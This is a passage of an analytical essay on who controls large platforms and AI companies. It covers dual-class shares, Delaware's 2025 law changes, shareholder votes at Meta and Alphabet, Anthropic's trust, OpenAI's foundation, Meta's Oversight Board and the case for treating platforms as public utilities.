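A sunset clause ends extra voting rights at a set date or event. In their 2017 paper, Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a limit of ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unaffiliated with the controller could vote to extend. Founders would have time to carry out their plans, but would then have to persuade other investors to let them keep their extra votes.

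Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. A ten-year limit would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2014 and 2022 unless other shareholders had extended them. Under a fifteen-year limit, the dates would be 2019 for Google, 2027 for Facebook and 2041 for SpaceX.

A clause that ends a controller's extra votes can also depend on the size of the controller's stake. If the votes ended when the stake fell below 10% of the equity, Zuckerberg would keep his for now. Page and Brin would lose theirs unless they own a good deal of Alphabet's non-voting stock, because their voting shares are only about 6% of the company.

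Founders write the charter before the public buys any shares, so it includes a sunset clause only if they accept one. Investors could refuse to buy shares without one, but the most sought-after companies have little trouble finding buyers. Once a company has listed, adding a sunset clause requires the controller's consent, as does switching to equal votes.

Stock exchanges could require every company they list to have a sunset clause. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2018 to set a seven-year limit, but neither did. Exchanges compete for listings, so one that acted alone would probably lose companies to its rival. Britain's financial regulator imposed a five-year limit on dual-class companies in its premium market in 2021, then dropped the limit for individual founders in 2024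 to attract more listings. The SEC cannot easily impose such a requirement, because a federal appeals court struck down its voting-rights rule in 1990.

Another approach is to exclude companies with unequal voting rights from stock indexes. Index funds buy whatever is in an index, so an excluded company has fewer buyers and perhaps a lower share price. If the effect were large enough, founders might decide that extra votes were not worth it. S&P Dow Jones Indices tried this in 2017, after the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public. It barred new dual-class companies from the S&P 500 and related indexes but let existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook stay.

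S&P dropped its ban on adding dual-class companies to its main indices in 2023. Excluding a company can hurt the investors the ban was supposed to protect, because a fund that tracks the index misses the gains if the company does well. Dual-class technology companies did very well on average in Ritter's figures. FTSE Russell, another index provider, requires only that public shareholders hold more than 5% of the votes, so a company whose founder holds 90% can meet the rule.

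### Vetoes, lawsuits and the 2025 changes in Delaware

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller have sometimes stopped one in court. Directors and controllers owe the company a fiduciary duty, and when they breach it, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company.

Delaware law matters most here. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Delaware companies make up 92% of the market value of US controlled companies, which together are worth more than $13 trillion. Including SpaceX, a Texas company that listed soon afterwards at $1.77 trillion, would reduce Delaware's share to about 81%.

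Delaware judges traditionally reviewed a deal between a company and its controller for "entire fairness", which required the controller to show that the price and the process were fair. A controller could avoid this review by getting two approvals in advance, one from a committee of independent directors and one from a majority of the votes held by unaffiliated shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that a controller needed both. Few controllers wanted to defend a deal in court without the unaffiliated shareholders' approval, so those shareholders had a real veto.

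In the best-known example among the platforms, Facebook planned in 2016 to issue non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company abandoned the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

Delaware then amended its law in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21. In a freezeout, where the controller buys out everyone else, the controller still needs public shareholders' approval to be protected from a suit. For any other deal, the approval of two independent directors is now enough. The directors do not need their own advisers, and a director who meets the stock exchange's test of independence generally qualifies. The amendments also limit which company records shareholders can inspect, which makes a suit harder to prepare.

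Bebchuk and Kastiel expect controllers to find two willing directors without much difficulty, because a controller can interview as many candidates as necessary and replace any who refuse. They think Facebook's abandoned plan would now generally succeed. Suppose Meta gave every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they own, and Zuckerberg sold all of his. His equity would fall from 13.5% to about 6.7%, while his votes stayed at 61%. He would then tolerate a company loss of up to about $1.5 billion to gain $100 million for himself, double the loss he would tolerate now.

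They also expect controllers to remove sunset clauses. Their review of charters with these clauses found that few require public investors to approve a change. Until 2025 the courts filled this gap. *Extending dual-class stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2024) describes how Delaware judges applied the entire fairness standard to extensions of dual-class structures, which gave the advertising company Trade Desk a reason to seek its unaffiliated holders' approval before extending its own.

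The other gains they predict are larger pay awards, the controller's purchases of big parts of the company, deals with the controller's other businesses, and moves to states with looser rules. They doubt that Delaware will tighten its law again, because companies can leave for Texas or Nevada.

To estimate the damage, Bebchuk and Kastiel use an index that scores countries from 0 to 1 on how well their law protects investors from self-dealing. They put Delaware at 0.75 to 0.9 before the amendments and 0.5 after. In earlier research comparing countries, a score 0.25 lower went with a stock market about 24% smaller relative to the economy. They warn against reading this as a precise forecast. The comparison is between countries that differ in many other ways, and the paper as a whole predicts what controllers will do, with no record yet of what they have done.

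Some scholars see the amendments as a partial correction. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that Delaware judges had recently departed from how they traditionally treated controllers, notably in the case over Musk's pay at Tesla. According to *Controlling Stockholders* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a judge on the Delaware court that hears these cases, replied in 2026 that entire fairness review had never been limited to buyouts and asset sales. If Fisch and Solomon are right, investors have lost protections they had for only a few years. Fisch agrees with Bebchuk and Kastiel that controllers now run many economically important companies.

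The amendments also changed who counts as a controller. *Influence without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) describes this as one of the most consequential parts of the bill. Delaware judges used to ask whether a shareholder had control in practice. Now a shareholder must have a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power comparable to a majority owner's. Zuckerberg still qualifies easily. Page and Brin each have less than a third of the votes, so Delaware law would treat them as controllers of Alphabet only if they had an agreement or understanding to act together.

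Opponents challenged the bill under Delaware's constitution, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (Redburn, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*). Any further change would have to come from the legislature.

### The Meta privacy case, and suing SpaceX

One fiduciary suit concerned how a platform treats its users. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to protect users' data. It later emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and in 2019 the company paid the agency a $5 billion penalty. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers, claiming they had knowingly let the company break the 2012 agreement. The shareholders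 wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in penalties and other costs.

The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled for $190 million on its second day. That is a large sum for a case of this kind, because directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, but it was less than 4% of the penalty the company had paid. Because the parties settled before Zuckerberg testified, the public never heard him answer questions about the penalty under oath.

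The money from the shareholder suit was for Meta, because the suit claimed harm to the company. Users whose data had leaked had to bring their own case, which Meta settled for $725 million in 2022. A fiduciary suit can punish directors for mistreating users only when the mistreatment also costs the company money. If a change to a feed algorithm were legal, profitable and bad for users, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

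SpaceX's shareholders have fewer options than Meta's because they must take disputes to arbitration, where proceedings are usually private and rights of appeal are narrow. The SEC discouraged companies from listing with such terms until September 2025, when it announced that mandatory arbitration would no longer delay an offering.

Since 2025, Texas law has also presumed that directors of listed companies act properly unless a shareholder proves something like fraud or intentional misconduct. It lets these companies require shareholders, alone or as a group, to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. At SpaceX's listing value, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion. If the company set that threshold, only a handful of the largest institutions could realistically sue.

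### What investors would do with more power

If all of these tools worked, investors would stop a controller from wasting $1 billion on a personal cause, but they might still prefer a profitable feed to one that was better for users. A controller who wanted to give up revenue to benefit users might even have to explain that decision to investors.

One reply is that large investors own shares across the whole stock market. Suppose a fund owns 7% of every listed company, and a change at Meta adds $1 billion to Meta's value but takes $3 billion from other listed companies. The fund gains $70 million and loses $210 million, so it should vote against the change even though Meta profits. This reply covers only harm that lowers the value of other listed companies, so it leaves out harm such as a false post misleading a voter.

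Another reply is that shareholders have consciences. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, instead of maximising market value. On this view, giving investors more votes would let decent people restrain a company that a controller runs badly.

As a rough test, the table shows support for each proposal on the 2026 ballots after subtracting Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, and Page's and Brin's at Alphabet, from the votes against it.

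| Proposal | Company | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Meta | 85% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 79% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Meta | 33% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Alphabet | 31% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 24% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | Meta | 21% |
| Data protection review of AI chatbots | Meta | 21% |
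| Report on data privacy | Alphabet | 15% |
| Report on human rights | Meta | 14% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | Meta | 11% |
| Report on "politicized content moderation" | Alphabet | 0.5% |

Investors voted overwhelmingly for proposals to give themselves more power, but no proposal about users or the wider public got more than a third of the independent vote. These latter proposals would have failed even with equal voting rights.

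A vote against a proposed report is weak evidence that investors do not care about the issue. Some may care about hate speech or privacy but think another corporate report would not help, or may object to the group behind the proposal. Fund managers cast most of these votes, and the savers whose money they manage might vote differently. Support can also be much higher. Sponsors of the proposal on hate calculated that it won more than 46% of independent votes at Meta in 2025. A year later it won 21%, and the totals do not show why support fell.

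The child safety result is harder to excuse because the issue also put investors' money at risk. Four weeks before the meeting, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook were failing to keep out children under 13, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover. Even without Zuckerberg's votes, shareholders rejected the proposal by eight to one.

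## Trusts, foundations and oversight boards set up by the companies

Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted down every proposal about users in 2026, so stronger shareholder rights might do little for the people who use a platform. Another approach is to give power to people who earn nothing from the company's profits. Anthropic has done this with a trust, OpenAI with a nonprofit foundation, and Meta with an Oversight Board that rules on disputed posts.

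If releasing a risky AI model would add $10 billion to a company's value, a founder with 10% of the equity would gain $1 billion, and one with 2% would gain $200 million. A trustee with no shares would gain nothing, and so could judge the risk without that temptation. Founders may want such a trustee because they doubt how well they will judge risks later, when more money is at stake and a competitor is about to launch. The arrangement may also help them recruit staff and win customers who would not trust a founder's word alone.

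A trustee with no financial stake loses no money by being careless, and usually learns about the company from the managers he or she is supposed to check. Founders who can replace the trustees or cut off their funding have put few limits on their own power.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business, like Anthropic, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

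The law mostly protects directors who choose safety over profit and does little to require that choice. Directors meet their duty to balance profit against other interests if they make an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need only $2 million of stock to do so, but a judge would rarely find that no sensible person could accept the board's decision.

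A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. In Delaware this requires approval by the board and a majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

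### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes, which lets them fill three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four through the only Class T share, which has no claim on profits.

Control of general votes by Anthropic's founders is new. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement before the listing.

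The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders decide by majority how to use the Class F votes, so any four of them direct the whole 50.1%. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority agrees, the votes follow the split among Class A holders, the ordinary shareholders. A founder majority can defeat a proposal that every Class A holder supports, but if the founders are deadlocked, a proposal with 60% of Class A votes passes with 60% overall. Outside investors therefore decide only when the founders are deadlocked, and hard questions about safety are among the likelier causes of deadlock.

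The Class F share expires once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require five of the seven to leave. If only three remain, the share is still in force, and any two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% together. That would reduce what they stand to gain from a reckless release, but also what they stand to lose from a bad decision, which is the problem Bebchuk and Kastiel describe with small-minority controllers.

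Once the Class F share expires, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies have long used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace all the directors in one election. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees would still elect a majority of the directors.

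The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first ones. Four of the five seats are filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

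The least clear part is how these terms can be changed. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let very large majorities of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the agreement that contains them. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed the pre-listing charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no clause for overriding the trust. The charter allowed the company to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way around the trustees must be in the unpublished agreement.

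The listing added Class E stock for employees other than the founders, but these employees can vote it only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders now need employees' support to do so. Many employees also own ordinary shares, so people with a large financial stake in the company would have the power to override trustees who have none.

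### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a profit-making arm, which became a public benefit corporation in the 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the equity, but its power over the board does not depend on that stake. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that this power covers every director, so the owners of the other 74% cannot choose any.

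Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. The attorney general can object if the company ignores the memorandum, both as a party to it and as the supervisor of charities in the state.

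The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI. If the company's value rises by $10 billion, the foundation's stake rises by $2.6 billion, which it can spend on charity. Its directors cannot keep that money, but they may come to believe that whatever makes OpenAI grow also serves the foundation's mission.

Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. To act as a check, a director who had approved a release on one board would have to object to it on the other. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

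A few members of the OpenAI foundation's board do not sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Another is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company board's meetings without a vote.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The members of Meta's Oversight Board, who include lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, decide whether particular posts should stay up on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Users can appeal to the board after losing an appeal within Meta, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can only advise on other matters, and Meta has 60 days to reply.

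In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board issued a binding order to take it down and recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases. In 2022 users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it issued 12 case decisions, overturning Meta in roughly three-quarters of them. In 2023 it added a shorter form of ruling and decided more than 50 cases. Its advice probably matters more than its rulings, since a change to a rule can affect millions of posts. It had made more than 300 recommendations by 2025, and by the board's count Meta had carried out or was working on about three-quarters of them. That figure counts a clearer notice to users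 the same as a change in what they may say.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back, which protects the board from punishment for an unwelcome ruling. But nothing obliges Meta to add more once the money runs out.

The board cannot make binding decisions about feed algorithms, the Meta AI assistant or the design of the apps. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Jerusalem Post. The board could only have given advice on that subject.

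### When the independent body objects

Suppose management wants to release a model or change a rule, and the independent body objects.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides if nobody steps in | Management | The chief executive or someone he designates | Management, and ultimately Zuckerberg |
| Objectors' legal power | Trustees can replace four of seven directors, and a majority of directors can overrule management | The safety committee can halt a release; the foundation can replace directors | The board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and can advise on rules |
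| Speed | As fast as the directors act, or the trustees replace them | Immediate, if the committee knows in time | Up to 90 days for a standard case, and 60 more for Meta to answer advice |
| Who can replace the objectors | Other trustees; founders and employees can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | The foundation's own board | The board's trustees, but not because of a ruling; Meta controls future funding |

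On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to delay these changes. In its first statement, the board welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. On 23 April, when the new rules had been in force for more than three months, it published a group of rulings that criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, and asked the company to assess their effect on human rights.

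Anthropic's trustees could do more, but only through the company's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. However, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To block a release, they would have to persuade the directors they elected to do it, or replace them with people who would. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that managers must leave such decisions to the board. The directors might therefore have to find out about a release and step in before it happened. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official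 Chris Liddell, would be the most likely to act first.

One empty seat can remove the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. The trustees filled all four of their seats only in April 2026, and one of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. loops found the seat still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For more than four months, he could have won a board vote on a release against all the trust's directors if the other two shareholder-elected directors had sided with him.

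OpenAI's committee has the clearest legal power of the three, but timing is its weak point. Under OpenAI's published safety framework, an internal advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether it is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead. Its members therefore need to understand the risk before the launch date, but they get much of their information from the people who want to launch.

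### Firing Sam Altman

The main practical test of such powers came at OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole company, and no investor could outvote them. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A law firm later reviewed the decision and found that they had acted within their authority.

OpenAI took Sam Altman back four days after its board dismissed him, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put in doubt.

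The directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its staff. They gave almost no explanation at the time, so employees who might have sympathised with them had little reason to take their side. The same review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led to the dismissal, so nobody yet knows how staff would react to a board that blocked a dangerous product and explained why.

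OpenAI's new safety committee may be in a stronger position than the old board because it can delay a model without removing the chief executive. Staff who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might accept a two-month delay. The committee's members could still face pressure from colleagues on the foundation's board who want the release, and that board decides who sits on the committee.

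A similar fight at Anthropic might be settled without a walkout. If Mowshowitz is right about the terms, founders and employees could vote to overrule the trust if its directors dismissed Amodei and the other founders and most of the staff wanted him back. That would be more orderly than OpenAI's four days, but the trustees would be weakest when founders and staff united against them. They would be much stronger if the founders disagreed among themselves, or if employees who had joined Anthropic because of its safety work sided with the trust.

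### What defenders reply

Defenders of these arrangements see the overrides as a safeguard, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody and can be wrong. Frazier calls the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." If the choice turns out badly, somebody has to be able to undo it. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how large a majority an override takes and who can supply that majority. Anthropic's critics are right that the company should publish the trust agreement.

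Another reply is that a power can have an effect even when no one uses it. Managers who know that a committee can halt a release may run more tests beforehand, or drop a plan they expect it to refuse. This is plausible, and most boards influence most chief executives this way. It is also very hard for outsiders to check, because a committee may go years without openly objecting whether managers respect it or ignore it.

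Defenders of Meta's board point out that Meta has to answer each recommendation publicly, and that the board's rulings give users an explanation they would otherwise never get. Few other large platforms offer anything similar. This is only half of accountability as defined earlier, though, since the people who receive Meta's reasons cannot impose consequences when the reasons are bad.

Protection from investors is probably the strongest argument for such structures. Anthropic warned buyers of its stock that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so shareholders who later complain about a cancelled product will have a weak case. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the company's stock listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. Investors can still sell, and a falling share price would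 hurt employees who hold stock and make it harder to raise money for computing.

Competitors may restrain the trustees more than investors do. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its research. A trustee who asks for a six-month delay will hear that another company is about to release something just as dangerous. The trustee may have no good answer, because the trust has no power over other companies.

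## Treating platforms and AI services as public utilities

A law can bind every competitor at once, which a company's own trustees cannot do. Public utility regulation leaves a necessary service in private hands but controls its terms, such as access, price and equal treatment. If Congress made Facebook a utility, Zuckerberg would keep his votes and his share of the profits, but he would lose control over some decisions that his votes now protect, such as whom to ban.

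### Railways, telephones and power

In the 1880s a railway was often a farmer's only way to get a crop to market, so its owner could ruin the farmer by refusing the crop or by charging a neighbour less. American lawmakers and judges treated railways as common carriers, businesses that must serve all customers on equal terms. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates and forbade undue preference for any shipper. In 1906 Congress barred railways from hauling most goods they had produced, because a railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to leave rival mines short of wagons. Lawyers call this kind of rule structural separation. Telephone companies later came under similar common-carrier duties, and may not disconnect a caller over political views.

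Local power companies usually have a monopoly, so state commissions review their prices. A commission typically lets the company collect

*R* = *C* + *rK*,

where *C* is its running costs, *K* is the capital it has invested and *r* is a fair rate of return. With running costs of $1 billion, capital of $4 billion and a 9% return, the company may collect $1.36 billion a year. If it sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay an average of 13.6 cents for each. Price review would do little for people who use Instagram or Google Search, because they pay nothing, but it could matter to advertisers and to businesses that buy access to AI models.

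American law has treated many other businesses as public utilities. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists grain elevators, wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Lawmakers never had a strict checklist for which businesses belonged, and Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes them as sharing a family resemblance. They tend to supply something that many other activities depend on, and competition tends to work badly in their markets.

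The leading case is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). In the 1870s nine firms ran Chicago's fourteen big grain warehouses and agreed on their prices every year. Illinois capped those prices, the firm of Munn and Scott refused to comply, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap. Chief Justice Morrison Waite drew on an old English doctrine that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control of it. Justice Stephen Field warned in dissent that this reasoning would let a legislature control any business. The Court more or less accepted that consequence in 1934, when it stopped limiting price regulation to a special class of businesses. The main constitutional obstacle to regulating platforms this way is therefore the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

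Utility law went out of fashion in the 1970s and 1980s, when Congress deregulated airlines, trucking and railways. *The New Utilities* (2018), by law professor Sabeel Rahman, argued for reviving it and applying it to services that have large economies of scale, that many people rely on, and whose users are vulnerable to exploitation, including some internet platforms. Morgan Ricks, Sitaraman and two co-authors published a textbook on the field in 2022, and Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) applied its tools to AI.

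### The argument step by step

The case for extending utility law to platforms rests on four claims:

1. People need the service and cannot easily replace it.
2. An owner's discretion over such a service is therefore power over the public.
3. A duty to serve everyone equally limits that power.
4. Lawmakers can define equal service for the service in question.

Justice Clarence Thomas defended the claim about necessity in April 2021, in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The case was about Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter, and the Supreme Court set the case aside because Trump had left office. Thomas agreed, but wrote separately that some platforms may resemble common carriers closely enough for legislatures to regulate them in the same way. He noted that one person controlled Facebook and two controlled Google. He rejected the argument that people can always use something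 else, comparing it to saying that a traveller could avoid a toll bridge by swimming the river.

The comparison to public utilities fits some platforms better than others. Most Americans do not use X, so it does not seem to be a necessity. WhatsApp is harder to give up, because a messaging service is only useful if the people you need to reach are on it. People can also depend on a service they do not use themselves. Someone looking for a plumber can switch from Google to Bing in seconds, but a plumber whom Google ranks on the fifth page cannot move customers to Bing. Whether a platform is a necessity therefore depends on the service and on who relies on it.

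### Power that nobody has abused

The philosopher Philip Pettit and other defenders of republican liberty, which is named after the political tradition of the Roman republic, reject the common view that freedom means not being interfered with. They give the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave does as he pleases, but only for as long as the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree. By the same reasoning, a platform's users would lose some freedom even if its controller never used it to favour an opinion or punish a critic.

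Pettit defines domination by saying that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies this definition to advertising and social media algorithms. He argues that these systems shape what people do and think at the discretion of the companies that build them, and that users have almost no way to hold those companies accountable.

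Platforms like Meta's and X fit the definition fairly well. Nobody inside either company can stop Zuckerberg or Musk from changing a feed, and users have no claim against them if the change is legal. Some users behave a little like the slave who humours his master. When they post about suicide, they write "unalive" because they believe the algorithm punishes the ordinary word, whether or not it does.

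The argument matters because it does not depend on evidence that owners bias their platforms, which is hard to get. If the argument is right, an owner with unchecked power wrongs the people subject to that power even when treating them fairly.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt this, holding that a kindly master's slave is less free only because the master might interfere, and that the loss shrinks as interference becomes less likely. On their account, evidence of how owners actually behave matters again. Users, unlike slaves, can also leave, so the wrong is serious only where leaving is hard, and the claim about power depends on the claim that the service is a necessity. The domination argument is therefore strong for a shop that gets all its customers through Instagram and weak for someone who could easily switch chatbots. It also applies to governments, since a regulator who could punish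 platforms at will would have the same kind of power over them.

Kramer rejects the republican account of freedom but still thinks that a company running a public forum has a moral duty to be neutral between opinions (quoted in Brown 2026, *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*). So the case for equal service does not need Pettit's republican theory, although that theory gives the clearest reason to act before anyone has misbehaved.

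### What equal service can and cannot do

Under utility law, customers can complain to a regulator about unfair treatment, and the regulator can demand reasons from the company and impose penalties. Applying this law to platforms and AI services would give users a form of accountability they do not get from shareholder votes, Anthropic's trust or the parts of Meta's business that its Oversight Board has no authority over.

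Utility regulation has sometimes protected the company from the public, though. AT&T, which long held a near-monopoly on American telephone service, forbade customers to attach other firms' devices to its phones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The federal regulator sided with AT&T until a court overruled it in 1956. Sitaraman answers the charge that businesses capture their regulators by noting that utility law has several goals, including building up the industry, so it is unsurprising that companies sometimes benefit. That explains some of the benefits but hardly justifies the ban on the Hush-A-Phone.

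Equal service also does nothing about quality. A feed that costs every teenager an hour of sleep treats all teenagers equally.

#### Removing a lawful account

The telephone model applies quite well when a company deletes the account of a user whose posts are all legal. The law could require the company to publish its grounds for removal, apply them to everyone, tell the user which one it relied on, and hear an appeal.

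Lawmakers would still have to decide which legal conduct justifies removal. Most spam and a good deal of harassment are legal, and a network that had to carry all of it would be worse for nearly everyone. Texas tried to solve this with a law that lets platforms ban types of content but not viewpoints. The distinction is sometimes unclear. For example, a rule against calling a group of people vermin could be seen as regulating either manners or opinions. But American courts already apply similar distinctions to public parks and universities, so the rule would be workable, though imperfect.

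Florida's 2021 law is a worse model because it protects some speakers more than others. It forbids large platforms to ban political candidates and sets daily fines for violations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Moody*. It also protects "journalistic enterprises" and requires platforms to apply their own standards consistently. In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* that a platform cannot treat everyone consistently while making exceptions for candidates and journalists. He also noted that platforms could face severe penalties if a jury later found two of their decisions inconsistent.

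A company that had to keep an account open could still make its posts almost invisible, so a rule against removal would be easy to evade without a rule on ranking. Brown argues that hiding a post from people's feeds can frustrate a speaker as much as deleting it, and so needs justifying in the same way. He cites an estimate that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of the views.

#### Ordering a feed

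A ranking rule is much harder to write. Suppose a user follows two accounts, one that posts 90 times a day and one that posts 10 times, and reads 20 posts in the evening. If every post has an equal chance of appearing, the user will see about 18 from the busy account and 2 from the quiet one. If every author gets equal space, the split is 10 and 10. If the newest posts come first, and the quiet account posted only in the morning, the split may be 20 and 0. Each of these rules treats people equally in some sense, and a legislature that chose one would be designing the feed.

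Florida's law forbids platforms to place posts by or about candidates "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than others". Judge Robert Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless a platform shut down, since every post in a feed is above or below some other post. The state replied that the law requires chronological order for these posts, but no Florida court has read it that way.

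Lawmakers might be able to write a narrower rule that forbids companies from raising or lowering posts because of who wrote them or because they criticise the owner. An inspector could test this by changing the name on a post and seeing whether its rank changed. The test would have to allow for legitimate differences, such as a feed ranking a cousin's post higher because the reader usually likes the cousin's posts. It would detect a secret list of favoured accounts, but not an algorithm that favoured angry posts in general, even if one political side were angrier.

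#### Answering a contested question

A railway can have a duty to treat shippers fairly because it carries their grain. When someone asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the chatbot generates the answer itself, so there is no equivalent of a shipper to treat fairly. The company can still owe users equal service in a limited sense that is easy to define, by giving everyone who pays the same price the same model at the same speed.

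Equal treatment of opinions is harder to define. If 70% of the public holds one view and 90% of specialists hold the opposite one, an answer might give the views equal space, follow the public or follow the specialists. A regulator would also have to decide which questions are contested, since few people want a balanced answer on whether the Earth is flat. The name-swapping test could again help an inspector show favouritism, for example if an assistant defended its owner's business record and attacked a rival's on the same facts. But it would not define a neutral answer.

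The utility argument therefore holds for access to an account when the service is necessary. Its last claim is doubtful for rankings and answers, where the argument supports at most a ban on a few kinds of discrimination.

### Is ranking the owner's speech?

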